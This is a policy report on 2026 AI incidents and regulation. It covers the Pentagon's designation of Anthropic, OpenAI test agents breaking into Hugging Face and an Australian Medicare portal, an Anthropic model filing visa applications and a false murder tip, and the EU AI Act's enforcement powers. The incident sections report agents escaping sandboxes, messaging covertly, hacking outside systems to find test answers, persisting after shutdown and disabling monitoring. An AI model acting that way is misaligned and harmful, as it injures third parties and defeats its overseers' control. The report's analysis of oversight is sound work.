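Judge Rita Lin had blocked the government's measures by the end of March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

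Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed its chief executive about the contract, writing "we are very close here". Officials were also discussing how the government could use Mythos. Lin concluded that Hegseth wanted to make an example of a critic.

According to National Law Review's *National Security Is “Not a Blank Check”* (2026), Lin gave three grounds for her ruling, each sufficient on its own: the government had retaliated against protected speech, it had denied Anthropic a hearing, and Hegseth had exceeded § 3252 and acted arbitrarily. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. She refused to suspend her ruling even briefly.

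#### The ruling in Washington

In Anthropic's challenge to the § 4713 designation, the federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority focused on how Anthropic trains Claude, reasoning that the company had "manipulated" the model in the statute's sense, whatever its motives, by training it to refuse certain tasks. This reasoning applies even if Anthropic has no control over the model after delivery, so it avoids the weakness Lin had found in the Pentagon's case. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the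 majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly during an important operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the statute treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading is more persuasive. Developers train nearly every commercial model to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading would let the Pentagon exclude almost any developer without suspecting it of bad faith. The majority was, however, following the ordinary meaning of a broad word Congress chose.

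The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned the other statute. The difference in statutes explains why the courts could disagree about what counts as a supply-chain risk, but not why Lin found retaliation and the majority rejected that claim. Lin also held that the Pentagon's procedural errors mattered. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority considered similar shortcomings harmless because a fuller process would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

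On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the wider bans remain blocked.

| | Fable 5 order | § 3252 designation | § 4713 designation |
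|---|---|---|---|
| What the law was written to control | Exports | Sabotage by an adversary | Tampering by any person |
| Ordinary judicial review | Excluded | Available | Available in the appeals court |
| First court decision | None | Blocked within the month | Request to suspend refused after a month |
| Latest position | Lifted after 18 days | Struck down | Upheld, rehearing requested |

### What citing a statute guarantees

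Citing a statute made Lutnick's order binding but did not require him to publish a test for deciding which models are too dangerous. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests Lutnick might have used. Under an incremental-risk test, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. Under a capability test, they restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

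Choosing between an incremental-risk test and a capability test would probably have settled the dispute over the jailbreak, because Anthropic's point about rival models is a good defence under the first and almost irrelevant under the second. Hoefer sees merit in both tests, since restricting one model achieves little if adversaries can use another, but officials who wait for proof of a new danger may act too late. He also warns that agencies may drift towards a capability test without announcing the choice, because that test is easier to administer. He says a published standard connecting CAISI's findings to restrictions is missing.

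A statute does not guarantee that the government will explain its reasons publicly, either. When California suspended Cruise's permits, it published its four legal grounds the same day. Lutnick sent a confidential letter, and the public learned its exact terms only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, what would resolve it, and whether other models posed the same risk. Commerce could have done most of that without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

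A right to sue also does not ensure a quick answer. When the FDA orders a food company to stop distribution, the company gets a hearing within two days. The appeals court in Washington took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, even on an accelerated schedule. A similar case about Fable 5 would have ended long after the model had returned, so quick relief would have required a judge to suspend the order early on.

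The Pentagon cases show how a statute can help a company challenge the government when ordinary review applies. Anthropic could argue about Congress's wording, and the difference between "an adversary" and "any person" contributed to its win in one court and its loss in the other. The Pentagon also had to produce its records in the California case, including the four-page memorandum. Because of § 4821, Lutnick never had to produce a comparable record of his reasons for restricting Fable 5.

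## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the official response

In June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI's internal tests entered an Australian government website, and the government did not hear about it for almost 12 weeks. In July, other agents from OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and nobody knew whose agents they were until a week after the attack ended. By contrast, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5 in June, officials knew which model worried them and which company ran it.

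### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July and says the agents obtained login details and a limited amount of internal data.

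OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar behaviour, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. By 5 July responders had found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

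Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Part of the problem was that information known to one team did not reach another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance.

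The main decisions after the attack began were as follows:

| Date | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No human told them to |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert exposed the agents' activity, and staff began stopping the tests | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and blocked the test | OpenAI |
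| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly | OpenAI |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked its weights | OpenAI |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it | OpenAI |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | OpenAI |

The shutdown of 23 July left another version of the research model running, which staff found and switched off on 29 July. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

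Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### What an authority could have ordered in July

The best opportunity to prevent the attack was probably on 5 July, when OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal system and the agents had not yet entered Hugging Face. An official with the power to suspend the tests would have had six days to act, but no official is known to have heard about the problem. Even if the takeover had counted as a critical safety incident under California law, the usual 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen a week after the attack ended.

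A faster report might not have been enough. OpenAI's responders believed they had fixed the problem, and they would presumably have said so to a regulator. To reach a different conclusion, officials would have had to read the agents' messages themselves or ask an outside evaluator to do it. They would also have needed the legal right to see records of a test on a model the company had no plans to release.

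Between 16 and 20 July, law enforcement had a complaint, but there was no company that anyone could send an order to. Hugging Face had already contained the attack on its own systems. Investigators could have tried to trace the agents through the other online services the agents had used, but OpenAI identified them within four days of the announcement, and a legal demand for records would probably have taken longer.

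After 20 July officials knew whom to contact, but OpenAI had already begun stopping the tests. An order could still have required OpenAI to carry out a broader shutdown or admit inspectors, who might have found the version that ran until 29 July. The export controls that Lutnick had used in June were badly suited to this, because they could perhaps have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the research model's weights, but American employees could have kept running the same tests.

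### The Medicare portal

Australia's case began earlier but became public later. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which a minister released in November, to reconstruct what followed.

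The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know about it for up to 54 of those days. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old test records after the Hugging Face attack, and then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The information then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government.

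OpenAI's choice of address probably added to the government's delay. On 10 September, the company emailed an inbox for public reports of security flaws at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff did not open the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the flaw for nine days.

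The breach did limited damage. The portal held totals, not patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later, after complaining to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company took to give notice and how it did so.

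OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

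Four weeks of silence was not justified, although it was reasonable to check the facts first to avoid a false alarm. The flaw in the portal stayed open during that time, and someone with worse intentions could have found it. A short warning in August would have let Services Australia close the portal, as it eventually did, while OpenAI went on investigating.

By September, Australia had nothing left to stop, because the agent had finished its task in June. The government could still close its own portal and investigate. It set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether Australian law was adequate for AI agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A power to halt AI systems would not have helped in June either, because no one in the government had noticed the break-in. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the break-in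 might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a duty could have removed most of the 29-day delay after OpenAI found the breach, but it could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed it. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests, and someone would have to check that they did.

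### Developers' pauses and their limits

OpenAI stopped the test that had caused the trouble, halted work on a whole family of models, delayed a major training run, and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour and publish their own findings. In late September, after an agent in a training run had got past a network control, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations.

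No authority is known to have ordered any of this, and delays are expensive for a company whose rivals are still training models, so developers do sometimes restrain themselves without a legal order. OpenAI also responded quickly in July, disclosing its role within about a day of linking the attack to its agents.

OpenAI decided when the danger was serious enough to justify stopping, and it misjudged this on 27 June and again when it restarted its tests on 7 July. It also decides which of its paused models can run again and under what conditions. A regulator might have made the same mistakes, but it would not have been weighing the danger against its own release schedule.

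OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. A group of its agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It acknowledged that it needed to disclose more but said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

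The three cases suggest that publicity affects how readily OpenAI discloses incidents. It disclosed quickly in July, after Hugging Face had announced the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. It kept quiet about the wiki until journalists found out. The Medicare breach is a partial exception, since OpenAI reported it without any public pressure about that incident, though late and to the wrong inbox. Without an independent count of incidents, outsiders cannot know how many a company has found and not reported.

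### The investigations that followed

OpenAI had contained the Hugging Face attack long before American authorities began asking who was to blame for it. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites reports that the investigation of OpenAI concerns the attack.

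Earlier in September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. A senator can embarrass a company, and a committee can demand documents and testimony, but neither can order a developer to change how it tests models. On 26 October the law firm Crowell & Moring still listed the FTC and congressional committees among the bodies investigating AI developers. Neither the FTC nor Hawley appears to have published any findings yet.

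California went further by suing OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack ended. He accuses OpenAI of breaching the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. He also accuses it of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

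Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The warnings OpenAI received in May and June support his claim, although a judge would also have to decide whether they made an attack on another company foreseeable. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified.

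Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). However, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

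The civil penalty would be $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than the company was spending on its review each day. The total could be much larger if the court treated every misled customer as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fines. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

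Bonta's case relies heavily on what OpenAI disclosed. Besides the 80 incidents, he cites its October announcement that agents used inside the company had disabled monitoring. Investigators would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had said nothing, and other developers may conclude that disclosure leads to lawsuits. A legal duty to report would reduce that problem, because a company that kept quiet would also be breaking the law.

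### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The federal government answered the break-ins with a pledge. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four commitments:

1. Monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining access to systems they should not enter.
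2. Keep an internal team to check that these controls work and fix any problems.
3. Hire an independent outside auditor to assess the controls.
4. Give an independent committee of the board responsibility for overseeing the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so nobody can fine a company for breaking it. The signatories suggested only that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

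Outside auditors could still catch mistakes like those of June and July, since an auditor who had read the earlier alerts might have asked why the test was still running. How well this works depends largely on the auditor's independence. According to CalMatters, a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to get more work. None of the four commitments requires a company to tell a victim or the government when something goes wrong, which was the main failure in the Medicare case.

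On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who will coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. MeriTalk reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but pointed out that nobody knew what authority came with it.

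The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that members agreed to commission a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, and Michael will build a system for developers to report incidents.

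#### Anthropic's visa applications

The Force made its first demand of developers before that meeting. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 in August and one in May. Officials had not processed any of them, and the model had not broken into the department's systems. Most reports do not give a year for the August applications, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to 2025, which would mean they went unreported for more than a year.

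Anthropic published its own account on 9 October. In one case, a model could not open the practice version of a government form, so it found and used the real website. In another, on 18 July, a model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. That nine-day delay was much shorter than OpenAI's 29 days, but the police still received the warning nearly three months after the tip.

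On the same day that Anthropic published its account, the Force's leaders told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, work with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. They called this process "not optional" and a national security duty. They also demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and make amends to those affected, according to a Polish news report, *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* (TVN24). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the statement as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

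UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the Force's leaders did not name a penalty for companies that fail to report or explain how anyone would check. They also do not appear to have cited a law that creates the duty. On the available evidence, the demand was a request worded as an order. Companies may still feel pressure to comply, because Ferguson runs an agency that can investigate them and take them to court.

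### Export controls as a threat

In an interview the day after the Force's first meeting, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* summarises this as a vow to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate with the government.

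Michael gave the example of Anthropic, which he said had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). That would put the refusal at about 3:20 p.m. on 12 June, although Anthropic's side denies refusing to resolve the problem.

An export order would probably have done little to contain any of the incidents in this section, since all of them came from tests inside a developer. It would punish the company by threatening the products it sells. A developer that expects to lose its main product for 18 days has a strong reason to report promptly. But Congress gave the Commerce Department control over exports, not over how well a company communicates with officials. Under US law, such a threat can also be unlawful coercion if officials use it to suppress speech.

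The federal and Californian measures differ as follows in what they require and who enforces them:

| Measure | Legally binding on developers? | Who checks | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | None stated |
| The Force's demand to report incidents | No known statute behind it | Nobody yet; Michael is building a reporting system | None stated, though Michael has mentioned export controls |
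| Export-control order | Yes, once the Commerce Department issues one | The Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties |
| California's lawsuit | Only if the court issues an order | The court | Contempt of court |

### Whether existing law is enough

The administration says the government does not need new rules to punish dangerous conduct. When Trump first announced plans for the Force in September, he wrote that officials would be "looking for BAD" and could find it with the existing criminal and civil justice system. Kupor made a more detailed case in October, citing product liability and corporate responsibility laws. According to MeriTalk, he also said the government should be able to verify developers' safety claims. He warned that slowing AI development would not stop other countries from advancing.

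California's lawsuit supports part of this argument. Bonta did not need an AI statute to bring it, and he is asking the court both to fine OpenAI and to change how it tests its models. General laws also do not go out of date within months, as detailed AI rules can.

Criminal law may be harder to apply. Hacking offences usually require that a person meant to gain access or knew it was unauthorised, and no one at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Prosecutors might argue recklessness instead, but that is enough for only some offences.

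The larger problem is that courts mostly act after the harm, and only if someone knows about it. Australia had a law against computer intrusion in June but could not use it until OpenAI's email arrived in September. Kupor's warning about rival countries does not resolve this problem, because a government can require a company to report a break-in, or to halt one unsafe test, without slowing the rest of the industry.

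The Cato Institute objects instead that the executive branch has too much discretion. It argues that officials can take a model off the market without a specific statute, a defined threshold of danger, published reasons or a way to appeal. A president could then punish a company for its political views and call it a safety measure. Cato treats Michael's remarks as a warning, since companies that fear undisclosed sanctions may feel they have no choice but to sign a "voluntary" agreement.

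Cato slightly overstates the legal position. Lutnick did cite a statute in June, though a poorly fitting one, and a company can still bring a constitutional claim against an export order. But Cato's main point is sound, because neither Michael nor the Force has defined cooperation. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, and the company has no published standard for judging whether that was soon enough.

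## The European Commission's powers under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose AI models. It can tell a developer to take a dangerous model off the European market. Legislators wrote this power for AI models, unlike the export law behind the Fable 5 order. By early December the Commission had sent developers questions but had apparently not restricted any model.

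The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

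These duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers whose models were already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### From an expert alert to a fine

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can start work on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the voting threshold as a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 experts. An alert allows the Commission to use its other powers to assess the matter, once it has informed the AI Board, which represents the member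 states. The alert itself does not impose any restrictions.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

The AI Office can also test a model itself, but under *Article 92* of the AI Act it must consult the AI Board first. It can test for compliance if the developer's answers were insufficient. It can also test to investigate a systemic risk, and in that case the text does not require it to send questions first. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows officials to demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging that would record what the officials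 do. AISI has to negotiate for this kind of access.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may request from a developer "where necessary and appropriate":

1. Steps to comply with the basic duties, such as documentation.
2. Measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
3. Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

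Under the AI Act, only a request to reduce a risk explicitly depends on an evaluation. Read literally, the Act would therefore let the Commission request a withdrawal, the most drastic measure, without having tested the model. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

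Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product law. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The FDA's food-recall power also lets officials act before a hearing.

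According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. The developer can also see the evidence in the Commission's file at that stage. Under *Article 101*, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

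A developer can also ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the developer persuades a judge to suspend it. This is ordinary judicial review, which Congress removed for most US export controls.

### What "request" means in Article 93

A request under Article 93 is a statutory power despite its polite wording, because the Commission can fine a developer for failing to comply, even if the developer has broken no other rule. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), describes developers' duties as "enforceable" through such requests.

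The Commission can request that a developer withdraw a model, but refusal carries no immediate penalty. The Commission must open a separate procedure to fine the developer, and Articles 90 to 94 do not let officials switch off the model themselves or require internet providers to block it.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that the AI Office headed its first information requests "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The heading could confuse developers, because under the rules for AI systems, such as chatbots, a company may decline to answer a simple request. The rules for models contain no such exception, so a developer that ignored the letter because of its heading would have risked a fine under Article 101.

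### How soon developers must report an incident

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". That duty is binding, but the Act does not give a number of days. The numbers are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that has signed it promises a first report within these periods after learning that its model was involved:

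- Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Missing a deadline in the Code does not automatically break the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect". But the Commission could cite a missed deadline as evidence of undue delay, and a developer that had promised to report in five days would struggle to justify taking thirty.

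Article 73 sets binding deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. The rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the deadlines cover almost nothing yet.

OpenAI documented the Medicare breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. If its agent had entered a European government's portal instead, and the breach had counted as serious, the five-day promise in the Code would have required OpenAI to report it to the AI Office by 17 August.

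### An emergency, step by step

Suppose an agent running on an American company's hosted model disables computers at hospitals in two EU countries. The company sells the model throughout the EU and has signed the Code. The full procedure would run as follows.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | Deadline | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The developer | Knowledge that its model was involved | "Without undue delay" in law, two days under the Code | Possible fine for breaking the reporting duty |
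| Expert alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at Union level | None | The developer has no part in it |
| Information request | The Commission | A stated legal basis and purpose | Set in the request | Possible fine |
| Evaluation | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | Set in the decision demanding access | Possible fine |
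| Request to withdraw the model | The Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Normally after 10 working days for a response, sooner if urgent | Possible fine |
| Fine | The Commission | Intentional or negligent breach or refusal | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings | The Commission can enforce payment through national courts |

This timeline uses illustrative times for the steps that have no fixed length. The developer reports on day 2, the panel votes on day 5 and the Commission sends questions on day 7. The developer answers by day 21 and gives testers access on day 28. Testing takes three weeks, ending on day 49, and the 10 working days for a response end on day 63. The Commission would therefore request withdrawal about nine weeks after the attack.

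Officials could move much faster by skipping steps. They do not need an alert or, apparently, an evaluation before requesting withdrawal, and they can postpone the hearing if the danger is urgent. If they found the developer's report convincing, they could in principle make the request on day 3. Nobody knows how long the Commission would take to agree on such a decision internally, because it has never had to make one.

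If the developer refuses on day 3, the difficulty is greater. The Commission would have to write preliminary findings and wait at least 21 days before it could impose a fine, so the earliest fine would come around day 24, and the model could keep running in the meantime.

### Interim measures for models

The AI Act gives the Commission no express power to order interim measures against a general-purpose model. The Commission added one in Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation, which came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can order urgent measures on a "prima facie finding of an infringement", that is, when a breach appears likely on first examination. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

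This power might not survive a legal challenge. The European Commission based the regulation on two articles of the Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. Neither article mentions interim measures, and the regulation's introduction does not explain where the power comes from. A developer could argue that only the EU's legislators could create such a power.

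The Commission could reasonably respond by citing *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). The Court of Justice held in that case that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. Article 5(3) also arguably adds little that is new, since Article 93 already lets the Commission request withdrawal and product law lets it postpone the hearing.

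The Commission also cannot fine a developer just for disobeying an interim measure, because Article 101 does not list that as a ground for fines. It would have to prove the underlying infringement or show that the developer had refused a request under Article 93. In an emergency, its safest course would be to cite both provisions in the same letter.

The requirement to find a likely infringement also limits the power. A model can become dangerous even if its developer followed the rules, such as when someone discovers an unexpected way around its safeguards. Officials could often argue that the developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk, but they would need some evidence of that failure as well as of the danger.

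### Whether another EU law would be faster

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission a clearer interim power. Article 70 lets it order interim measures if users face a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely. The measures last for a specified period, which the Commission can renew. If a company disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

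The Commission threatened TikTok with such measures in April 2024. It opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos, and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

However, the interim power covers only online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated as very large. The Commission can use it against an AI tool built into a social network, such as Grok on X, but not against a model that businesses access directly through the developer's servers. Regulators can also act quickly under data protection law, which Italy used against ChatGPT in 2023, but only on problems with personal data.

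Since August 2026 the AI Office has had stronger powers over AI systems than over the models inside them. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot. The European Parliament and Council made the AI Office responsible for most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude.

| | Models | Systems built by the model's developer | Very large platforms |
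|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Act, Articles 90–94 and 101 | AI Act, Articles 75–75d | Digital Services Act |
| Urgent measures | In the implementing regulation, not the Act | Corrective measures, including withdrawal | Interim measures in the law itself |
| Daily penalties for refusal | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Power to enter premises in the EU | None stated | Yes, with a judge's approval where national law requires it | Yes |

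Legislators also used the word "order" in the new rules for systems but kept "request" for models, so in an emergency the AI Office might prefer to act against a chatbot rather than the model behind it. But it would need a breach of the rules for systems, and those now in force mostly concern forbidden uses and labelling. A chatbot that helps someone attack a hospital might not break either kind of rule. Even if the chatbot were withdrawn, other companies could still use the same model in their products.

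### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set covered safety, security, independent testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other covered copyright and training data summaries, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries or joined informal talks.

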